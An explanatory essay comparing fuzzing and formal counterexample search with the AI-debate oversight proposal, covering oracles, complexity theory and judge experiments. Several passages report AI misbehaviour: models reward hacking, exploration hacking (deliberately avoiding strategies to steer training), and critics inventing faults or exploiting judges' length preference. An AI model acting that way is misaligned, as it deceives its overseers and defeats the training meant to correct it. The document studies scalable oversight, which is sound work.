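# Where the analogy between counterexample search in programs and refutation in AI debate breaks down

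## How counterexample search and AI debate work

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the system that persuades the judge earns a reward. Proponents hope that false answers will lose because the reward gives the opposing system an incentive to find their flaws.

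Software engineers and logicians have been automating the search for flaws for much longer. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco use it on their own products. Theorem-proving software has similar tools that look for cases where a conjecture fails. Both look for a counterexample, which is a concrete case, such as an input, that shows a general claim to be false. Refutation is a broader term for whatever shows a claim or an argument to be wrong, which is a counterexample in a program and a line of attack that survives the opponent's replies in a debate.

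### The fuzzing loop

In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) trace the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. Such a test checks an implicit general claim about the target program, roughly that no input will make the program do something it must not do, and a single counterexample disproves that claim.

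Purely random fuzzing is still useful, but the most widely used fuzzers today, AFL and its successor AFL++, also use a little information about what happens inside the program being tested. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes the loop they follow. The fuzzer starts with a small collection of saved inputs, called seeds, which are usually ordinary files that a person wrote, such as a few valid images for an image viewer. It picks one seed, favoring small ones and ones it has not picked before, and makes between 16 and many thousands of altered copies. AFL++ has 32 kinds of alteration, which range from flipping one random bit to deleting a block of bytes or pasting in a block from another seed. In its main stage, the fuzzer applies between 2 and 16 of these to each copy.

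The fuzzer then runs the program on each altered copy. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as a potential bug for a person to inspect. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection to alter again later. It repeats this process until the time limit, often after hundreds of millions of alterations.

An oracle decides whether a run counts as a failure. Manès and colleagues define a bug oracle as a program that determines whether a given execution of the target violates a specific security policy. In early fuzzers, the only policy was that the target should not crash. The policy can be stricter, since an oracle can test for any violation detectable from the run itself. The oracle does not need information about the program's purpose or the cause of a failure, but it can misclassify a run.

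The other half of the loop is coverage feedback. The fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reached and uses that record to choose its next inputs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 survey, describes how the fuzzer AFL keeps this record.

Small probes in the target program record each jump between blocks of code in a table. After every run, AFL checks the table for new jumps and keeps the input only if it finds some. This lets the search build on inputs that didn't cause a failure. If the image viewer has a flaw in how it handles a rare compression format, an input that reaches the code for that format is a much better starting point than the holiday photo it came from, even if it doesn't trigger the flaw.

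### Counterexamples to conjectures

A proof assistant is software in which a person writes a formal proof and the machine checks every step. Users often lose hours trying to prove false statements, so the main systems include tools that look for counterexamples. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the proof assistant Isabelle, gives the example of a user who conjectures that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the original order. A tool named Quickcheck immediately finds a counterexample with two one-element lists, [a] and [b]. Joining and then reversing them gives [b, a], while reversing each and then joining them gives [a, b]. Quickcheck finds such cases by generating values, at first only random ones and in later versions every small value in turn, and evaluating the statement on them. A companion tool, Nitpick, looks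 for a small finite model in which the conjecture is false, using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies it. *Integrating Testing and Interactive Theorem Proving* (2011) treats random testing and solver queries as the two standard techniques, and notes that failing to find a counterexample does not show that the conjecture is true.

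Newer tools also separate guessing from checking. *SeQLean* (2026) applies Plausible, a testing library for the proof assistant Lean, to pairs of database queries that are supposed to be equivalent. The tool generates databases, runs both queries on each, and shrinks any database on which the results differ to a minimal example. It reports a failure only with a proof of that failure. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), a language model proposes a counterexample, and a second model must then write a formal proof that it works. A bad guess therefore wastes only computing time. However, Plausible cannot directly test a statement that some object exists, according to *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), because refuting it would mean checking every candidate.

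### The debate game

The debate proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They start from the observation that people can often judge work they could not do themselves, but that some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw. Its criticism might be flawed too, however, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and so on. The simplest version of the game runs as follows:

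1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

In AI debate, the judge might be told to favour the agent that said the most useful true thing. Neither agent is told to defend a falsehood.

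Irving and colleagues use a question about where to go on holiday as their running example. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones, so most of what could be said about beaches or the Alaskan summer never comes up. An agent that abandons its line, for instance by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. Irving and colleagues argue that if both agents are strong, one such line is evidence about the whole tree, and they support this with a theorem about idealised debaters with unlimited computing power.

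The agents learn to debate well through self-play, a form of training in which copies of one model compete and earn reward for winning. After each verdict, the training procedure makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, compares this to the training of AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing itself. After training, a user can take the agent's opening answer and skip the debate.

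For years, experiments mostly tested debates between people or between models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model to debate solutions to mathematics problems. One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution, and another copy, Bob, criticises it. A weaker model with fixed weights then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The game differs slightly from the 2018 version because Bob offers no answer of his own. Debate training raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points over training without a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for longer. The researchers had to limit the length of Bob's critiques to get these results, because without a limit Bob soon won on almost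 every problem.

### The honesty claim and exploration failure

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings but not others. Where it holds, a liar can expect to lose, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth and look for counterarguments the other missed.

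Informal games that OpenAI researchers played among themselves show where the intuition behind debate comes from. Two people see a photograph, and a third, who cannot see it, has to decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. The honest player says that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, but then there should also be green above or below it, and each further lie has to fit more facts. The honest player tended to win. This result is encouraging, but the case is easy because the honest player can see the eye.

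For a lie in a long technical argument, debate relies on the assumption that the honest debater (the one arguing for the true answer) finds the refutation. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, note that in the classic form of the game, a debater who cannot identify the flaw in the opponent's argument loses. Self-play helps a little because it keeps the two debaters equal in ability, but a debater who can construct a misleading argument may not be able to find the flaw in one, and some flaws may be too hard for either debater to find.

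An exploration failure occurs when a refutation exists but the model never produces it during training. Reinforcement learning shifts a model towards whatever scored well, and an objection the model never tries gets no score, so the model never learns it. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the decisive objection in any one debate, and training includes 100,000 independent debates in which the objection would apply. The chance that it never appears is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90 percent. Meanwhile, the model keeps winning debates with the lie, so training makes the lie more common.

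Language models show this sort of failure, although the clearest evidence comes from tasks other than debate. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models trained in small simulated environments settled on exploitative strategies and never tried the safe or optimal one. Scoring individual steps more finely did not help, because there was no good attempt to score. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the outcome but did not prevent it. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple search routines beat language models on a range of interactive tasks. In a task that amounts to finding the highest hill, the models often committed early to a lower one and spent most of their remaining attempts around it. These results give reason to doubt that a debater will find a rare objection just because the objection would win, though it would be rash to estimate a failure rate for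 debaters from them.

The failure requires no bad intent. Buhl and colleagues worry most about a deliberate version, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They list training that gets stuck unintentionally as a separate danger and say they have no good evidence against it. Irving and colleagues had already described how debaters could lose the skill after learning it. Both agents become honest and forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. The one experiment in their paper could not show either problem, because its debaters had no learned skill that could stall or be forgotten. They revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier and chose each pixel by a tree search with 10,000 trial continuations per move.

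### The parts side by side

People compare fuzzing with debate because in both, one flaw can refute a broad claim, and checking the flaw ought to be much easier than finding it. Some of the examples in the 2018 paper are already close to formal checking. In one, Alice claims that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and names the lemma where the first mistake occurs. The agents then narrow the dispute to a single inference, simple enough for someone outside the field to judge. In another, two copies of a Go program settle which move is better by playing to the end, where the rules determine the winner. If debate in general worked like this, the long record of fuzzing would be a reason to expect trained opponents to find the flaws in false arguments too.

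That record, however, comes from a system with several parts, and the table pairs each with its counterpart in debate. Each pairing is tested separately below, because a judge could closely resemble an oracle even if wins and losses were a poor substitute for coverage feedback.

| Part of the search | Programs and theorems | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What is under attack | A program or a theorem | An answer and the argument for it |
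| The attempt to break it | An input | An objection |
| What decides whether the attempt worked | The oracle | The judge |
| What steers later attempts | Coverage feedback | Wins and losses |
| When the search stops | The test budget runs out | The debate ends |

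## What refutes a program and what refutes an argument

A fuzzer can use one input to refute a claim about a program because the claim has the form "for every x, P(x)", where x is an input and P is a property a machine can check. Many claims people argue about have other forms, and refuting those takes more than a single case.

### Claims that one case refutes

Suppose a programmer claims that a new sorting routine returns the numbers in any list in ascending order, but the routine has a bug and never moves the last number. A fuzzer gives it the list [7, 3, 9, 4, 8, 1, 6, 2] and gets back [1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 2]. This output proves the claim false, however the programmer explains the routine's design.

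Anyone with a copy of the routine can rerun it on that list and see the same wrong output. (Failures that depend on timing may not recur.) The tester can also shrink the eight-number list to one that gives a much better clue to the bug. Delta debugging, the standard method for this, removes parts of a failing input and keeps each removal after which the program still fails. Here it tries the first half, [7, 3, 9, 4], and the routine returns [3, 7, 9, 4], which is still wrong. It halves the list again, and the routine returns [7, 3] unchanged, which is also wrong. The routine handles the one-number lists [7] and [3] correctly, so the method stops at [7, 3]. Many tools then try simpler values and end with [2, 1], which the routine also returns unchanged.

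Nobody has to trust the finder of this counterexample, which is its most important property for the comparison with debate. The list could come from a random generator, a rival company or an AI system with a record of lying, and the programmer could still check it by running the routine once. The finder doesn't need a reason to suspect the routine.

All of this assumes that both sides accept P. If the programmer had wanted descending order, [2, 1] would be the right output.

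### Claims that need a strategy

Suppose a delivery company claims that for every order there is a route that gets the parcel there by noon. This claim has the form "for every x there is a y". If a critic names a parcel for an island village, the company can propose the morning ferry. If the critic shows that the ferry does not run on Sundays, the company can propose a private boat. To refute the claim, the critic needs an order for which every route fails. The critic therefore needs a strategy, which is a rule that gives a winning reply to whatever the other side says.

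If there are only four routes, the critic can list them with the fault in each, and the judge can check the list. This is impractical in a longer dispute. If each side speaks ten times and the company has 20 options at every turn, a complete table of the critic's replies has to cover 20^10 sequences of company moves, or about ten trillion, and the judge sees only one of them. A transcript in which the critic wins shows only that the critic beat the moves the company made. Its value as evidence therefore depends on how well the company played, whereas the list [2, 1] refutes the sorting claim however badly anyone argues about it.

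Claims about programs are not always easier to refute than claims in arguments. "This program always finishes" means that the program eventually stops on every input. A run still going after an hour does not refute it, and no general method can settle all such claims. Testers usually substitute a claim such as "the program stops within ten seconds on every input", which one slow input refutes. Some claims in ordinary arguments are just as easy to refute. "Nobody on the committee voted against the plan" is false if the minutes record one vote against it.

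In 2018, Irving and colleagues made the difference precise by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If an AI system makes one statement and this judge checks it, the pair can solve the problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. "Does this routine ever fail on a list of up to 100 numbers?" is such a problem if the routine is fast, and the failing input [2, 1] is the proof.

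If an opponent may reply once, the question is whether there is a statement x such that the judge still sides with x after every possible reply y. This is one level higher in a hierarchy of problem classes, and each further turn adds another level. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this.

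The gain from NP to PSPACE depends on optimal play. A won debate is a proof only if the loser had no better move, whereas a single statement that passes the judge's check is a proof no matter who made it. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power to find their best moves. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" because they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

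### Refuting an argument without refuting its conclusion

Another complication in debate is that an objection often refutes the argument for an answer without showing that the answer is wrong. Suppose the question is whether a certain bridge can carry a 30-tonne lorry. Alice says yes, because the council built the bridge in 2005 and every bridge it has built since 2000 can carry 40 tonnes. Bob produces a photograph of the bridge's plaque, which is dated 1995. Alice's argument fails, which leaves the question as open as it was before she spoke. The bridge may well be strong enough, since engineers could have reinforced it, or the council could have built strong bridges in the 1990s too.

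By contrast, the sorting routine's output for [2, 1] contradicts the claim that the routine works. The closest parallel in software to refuting an argument is finding a mistake in a proof that the routine works, which still doesn't provide a list that the routine sorts wrongly.

A judge who catches Alice in a false premise therefore needs another assumption before rejecting her answer. The usual assumption is that if the answer were right, a capable Alice would have found a sound argument for it, and would have used it because she knows that false steps lose debates. This is reasonable for a long calculation, because a correct result comes with a correct calculation. It is much weaker for judgments like an experienced doctor's diagnosis, which may be correct even if the doctor explains it poorly. If the judge rejects such answers, training will favour answers that are easy to defend, and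 some of those will be false.

### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Debate theorists have tried to recover something like [2, 1], a small object that a judge can check without trusting either side. They make Alice commit to details, then let Bob choose which detail the judge checks.

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example, which can be shown on a small scale. Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, but there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her count in two, so she says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges that half. Alice splits again and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second range. She now claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and another in the pair 14 and 15, and Bob challenges the second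 pair. Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She picks 15, and the judge shows that it is not prime by dividing it by 3.

Alice could have put the lie elsewhere, but a wrong total always leaves a wrong count in at least one half. Each split halves the range, so about 30 splits narrow the numbers up to a billion down to one. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number. This still assumes capable debaters, because Alice would also lose if she had the right total but split it wrongly.

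In this game Bob has to know which half contains the lie, which may take an enormous amount of computation. The 2018 theorem allows him that much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount. In the simplest one, Alice writes out the whole computation that leads to her answer, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and decides the debate on whether the step is correct.

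If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, whichever side it is on. It wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The judge consults a human a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. The word "doubly" means that both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently.

The protocol also covers tasks that involve human judgement at many points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which Alice must exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. For each study, she states the probability that a person would see such a flaw. If she says 75 percent for one study and Bob disputes it, the judge shows that study to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. In this version, the honest side wins with a probability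 of at least 60 percent, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring that probability as close to 100 percent as desired.

The guarantee requires that small errors in the individual judgements do not change the final answer much. An average of a thousand people's opinions meets this condition, but a test of whether an odd number of them said yes fails it, because changing one vote reverses the result.

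The fixed number of human judgements can also be very large. If errors in the individual judgements change the probability of the final answer by no more than their own size, the published protocol has the judge draw 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples for the disputed step, which is about 20 million. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, and a practical version could surely use fewer. The theorem shows how the amount of work grows with the length of the task, but it doesn't estimate that amount.

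Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that a sufficiently patient person could have checked Alice's whole transcript, and that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately. They leave open what happens when human judgements are wrong on some questions, or when a computation is too long for any person to check in full. In the second case, a liar may be able to produce an argument that the honest debater cannot feasibly refute. A later design, prover-estimator debate, addresses this problem.

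*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does. Its main theorem is that a judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each length of question.

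The proof applies the same method to the judge. Alice and Bob debate as usual, and then Alice writes out the judge's reasoning as a circuit of logic gates, with a value for every gate. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. Alice loses if, for example, she wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 1 gives 0. In a circuit with a million gates, the pointer takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

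The paper gives the example of a million-bit question, which needs only around 20 queries however hard the problem is. This figure is closer to the minimum than to a typical one, because the proven upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the bound would be 43 bits. The judge would still read very little, but the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and both know the judge's circuit. The paper lists as open problems whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power, for a judge that is an opaque language model, and for debates between actual language models.

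With either protocol, Bob ends up with an objection, such as "Step 4,117 is wrong", that has most of the advantages of [2, 1]. It is short, and the judge can check it without trusting him. But Alice first has to write her argument as a series of steps, each with a check that everyone accepts. A computation already has that form, but an argument about whether a new law will reduce burglary would have to be converted into it, which could be harder than judging the argument directly.

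### An experiment on code and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether concrete objections help a real judge, using two sets of tasks where they could establish the truth independently. One set consisted of 976 competitive programming problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The other was the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

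Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the main experiment after pilot debates in which the correctness of the final answer did not match the soundness of the argument. In one, the critic approved a solution with the right final number without checking the claim it rested on. Grading by the final number would have counted that as a success for debate.

In each debate, a strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues to the judge without an opponent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen side. Elasky and colleagues instead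 let the consultant defend its own answer, which makes consultancy harder to beat because the consultant never has to argue for something it would reject.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also had another model, Claude Opus, review the judges' written verdicts and record how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

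| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
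| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all cases, while wrongful rejections barely changed. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not have this effect in either of the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it.

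In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the objection as testimony to summarise and weigh against the proposer's word. Those judges also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken.

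One of the programming problems shows how a good objection can lead a judge to a counterexample. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The proposer's code rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample cases and one trivial case, then approved the code. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and wrote a new test with three nodes and a total of 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the code should have reported that no tree exists, but it built one anyway. This is a counterexample of the same kind as [2, 1].

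The gpt-oss judge rejected an equally good objection. The critic said that the program gave the wrong output for n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The program printed 4, although the critic mistakenly said that it printed 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with a confidence of 0.99. Running the program on n = 0 would have shown the error, but the judge had only text to work with.

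Critics also invented faults. On the puzzles they objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7 percent of all cases, but on code they did so in 3.0 to 10.7 percent. In one debate the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and said the program failed. The proposer pointed to the missing line, and the critic repeated the trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that false traces are more common on code because they look plausible to a judge who cannot run the program, whereas an invented puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples. If a fuzzer reported such a failure, running the program again would not reproduce it. An objection can also persuade the judge for reasons unrelated to its truth. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics exploited the judge's preference for long answers.

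The programming results also depend on an agreed standard of correctness. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate below consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and attributed this to judges who endorse plausible arguments when both debaters are wrong. On one of the code benchmarks, the judge appeared to approve 90 percent of wrong solutions after a debate, against 30 percent when it saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute the 90 percent figure to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first day and the last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten dates and the judge approved, but the test required nine because it used a different version of P from the debaters.

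How far the May results generalise is uncertain. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. The two conditions for success were always either both met or both unmet, so the data cannot show which matters more, and both may simply reflect more capable models. An AI reviewer produced the figures for checking, and no person has verified its labels, although a fall from 82 to 31 percent is too large to be sampling error. The gain also varied a lot with the set-up. The larger Qwen pairing gained 14.0 points with the original judge prompt, 7.3 with a simpler one, and 3.3 with the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by the same researchers, reports gains for the same three pairings across code, logic and mathematics.

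The exchange of rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who saw the full debate. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the later turns extend debate beyond NP. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the result. A single input can refute the claim that a program gives the right output for every input, and a single wrong cell makes a puzzle answer wrong, so a critic who has found the flaw can state it in one turn. The experiment is good evidence that a weak judge can use a concrete counterexample, but it hardly tests disputes in which the refutation is a strategy. It also measured only the judges' verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals may still be useful in training.

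## How a program test decides that something failed

A fuzzer can report wrong output only if someone has given it a rule for recognising it. If a sorting routine returns the list [2, 1] unchanged, anyone can see the mistake, but several common rules would not catch it. Comparisons between fuzzing and debate often overlook this dependence on rules when they assume that a program test gives a clear-cut verdict, while a judge only gives an opinion.

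### Seven kinds of oracle

The table ranks seven oracles from weakest to strongest, with a sorting routine as the example.

| Oracle | A failure it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The routine crashes on an empty list | Any wrong answer delivered without a crash |
| Memory sanitizer | The routine reads one position past the end of the list | Wrong answers from a program that uses memory properly |
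| Assertion | The output is shorter than the input, which a check in the code forbids | Anything the programmer wrote no check for, such as the order of the numbers |
| Comparison of two implementations | The new routine and an older one return different lists | Mistakes that both share |
| Metamorphic relation | Shuffling the input changes the output | Mistakes that affect both runs alike, such as always sorting in descending order |
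| Full specification | The output is not the input's numbers in ascending order | Requirements that the specification leaves out |
| Proof kernel | A proof that the routine meets its specification has an invalid step | A specification that differs from what its author meant |

A memory sanitizer is extra code that checks how the program uses memory while it runs. An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code or the test. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. A proof kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. A proof it accepts can cover every possible run, whereas the other six oracles check only the runs that someone tries.

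The buggy routine that returned [2, 1] never moves the last number. It passes the first three checks because it doesn't crash, stays within its own memory and loses no numbers. Comparing it with a working routine exposes the bug. Shuffling the input does too, because the routine returns [2, 1] for one order and [1, 2] for the other. The ranking is only rough, since a metamorphic relation, such as the shuffling check, can expose a mistake that two implementations share, which comparing them would miss.

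Crashes remain a popular oracle because a fuzzer can watch for them in almost any software. But Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic note in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) that faults in a program's logic can go undetected if they cause no trouble while it runs. An invoicing program that adds the tax twice would pass. Some programs also suppress their own crashes, which leaves this oracle with even fewer failures to detect.

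Crashes reveal few errors in computer chip designs. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 fuzzers for hardware designs and found that a wrong design rarely crashes the simulator that runs it. Engineers therefore have to define every class of failure they want to find, and "anything not checked remains invisible." One of the paper's examples is a component that controls access to memory in OpenTitan, a widely used security chip design. The component's tests include a reference model, which computes the expected response to each request, and an assertion that a refused read returns only zeros. Even a good reference model of a processor's official behaviour may miss a leak of secret data if all the official results are correct.

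### The oracle problem

In software testing, the "oracle problem" is the difficulty of knowing whether a program's output is right. Donaldson (2026) came across a severe case in compilers for shaders, the small programs that draw images on graphics chips. Shader languages leave the precision of arithmetic loose so that they can suit many different chips. A shader therefore has no single correct image for a tester to compare the output with.

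Donaldson and his colleagues solved this with a metamorphic relation. Their tool, GraphicsFuzz, takes a shader and makes variants that should draw the same picture, for instance by adding code that never runs. It draws the original and the variants on the same device. Small differences can come from rounding, but a large one means the compiler has a bug. The tool found bugs in every combination of chip and driver the team tested. One of them let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

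Donaldson also describes a relation for testing databases. Suppose a table has five rows, and the values in column c are 3, 5, 8, 9 and a blank. The tester asks for the rows where c is greater than 5 (8 and 9), the rows where it is not (3 and 5), and the rows where the comparison has no answer (the blank). Together, the three results must contain the same rows as a request for the whole table. If a row is missing, the database has a bug, and the tester can find it without knowing the right answer to any request. However, the test would not detect a missing row if the database also left it out of the request for the whole table.

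Comparing two implementations also avoids the need to know the right answer, but the tester must still work out what a difference means. Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim (2026) give an example in *SmartOracle* with three engines that run JavaScript. When a program requests the text of a certain kind of function, two of the engines leave out the function's name and the third includes it. All three are correct, because the official standard allows both outputs. Their set-up produced more than 10,000 distinct differences in two days on 50 processor cores, and most differences of this kind are legitimate.

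A computer can establish that two outputs differ, but someone has to read the standard to decide whether either is wrong. Even after software has grouped similar differences, a novice may need more than 30 minutes for each group. Srinivasan and colleagues gave this work to a team of language-model agents that consult the standard and run the code. On past cases, the agents recognised 84 percent of the real bugs, with a false positive rate of 18 percent. The agents also found eight new bugs. The contrast with a debate judge is much weaker here, because the verdict depends on how a language model reads a text.

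When testers have no specification or second implementation to compare against, they often record what the program does now and treat any later change as a failure. This catches new mistakes but accepts all the existing ones. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the function wrongly changes the original, a test based on its current behaviour may pass only when the function makes that mistake.

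Zhao and colleagues instead trained a model to predict from the code whether a test should pass or fail. They compared it with an earlier model, SEER, on software projects that were new to both, where 9.1 percent of the cases were failures. SEER was right in 86.7 percent of cases, but approving everything would have been right in 90.9 percent. SEER caught only 3 percent of the failures. The new model caught 23 percent, but about five in six of its alarms were false. Zhao and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

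### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof kernel can confirm that a program or theorem satisfies a full specification, but someone still has to write the specification and can get it wrong. Suppose a programmer defines sorting only as "the output is in ascending order." A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this definition, and a kernel would rightly accept a proof that it does. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch such a mistake, and that reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that AI systems write the proofs.

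A counterexample can refute a statement as written even when the statement its author meant is true. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0. If a newcomer states that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers, the kernel can certify a = 2 and b = 3 as a counterexample, because the left side equals 3. The newcomer had ordinary subtraction in mind, for which the equation is true.

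In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, shared the news on a forum for Lean users and asked whether it was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement, because there seemed to be an issue with it. The problem turned out to have an easier and a harder version, and Aristotle had proved the easier one. The proof was valid, but Lean's kernel could not check whether it proved the version mathematicians cared about.

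Official standards can also differ from what their designers intended. Donaldson's group found this in SPIR-V, a standard language for programming graphics chips, whose rules on the order in which instructions run were complex and ambiguous. They wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the text of the standard, the existing tests, a checking tool and the judgement of engineers who knew the language. Whenever two of these disagreed, at least one was wrong. This led to simpler rules, which became part of the standard. The process worked because people who knew the purpose of the rules could say which side of a disagreement was right, a judgement that a kernel cannot check.

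### Errors in trusted checks

Even if the formal statement is right, the kernel may have a bug. The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a complete Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of a bug in how its kernel handled certain data type definitions.

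The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the bug let a malicious program get a proof of any statement, even a contradiction, past the kernel. A second checker, Nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Two independent checks give good protection against accidental errors, but much less against someone who looks for a separate bug in each. Machine Logic's blog post about the episode, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that people have found bugs like Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

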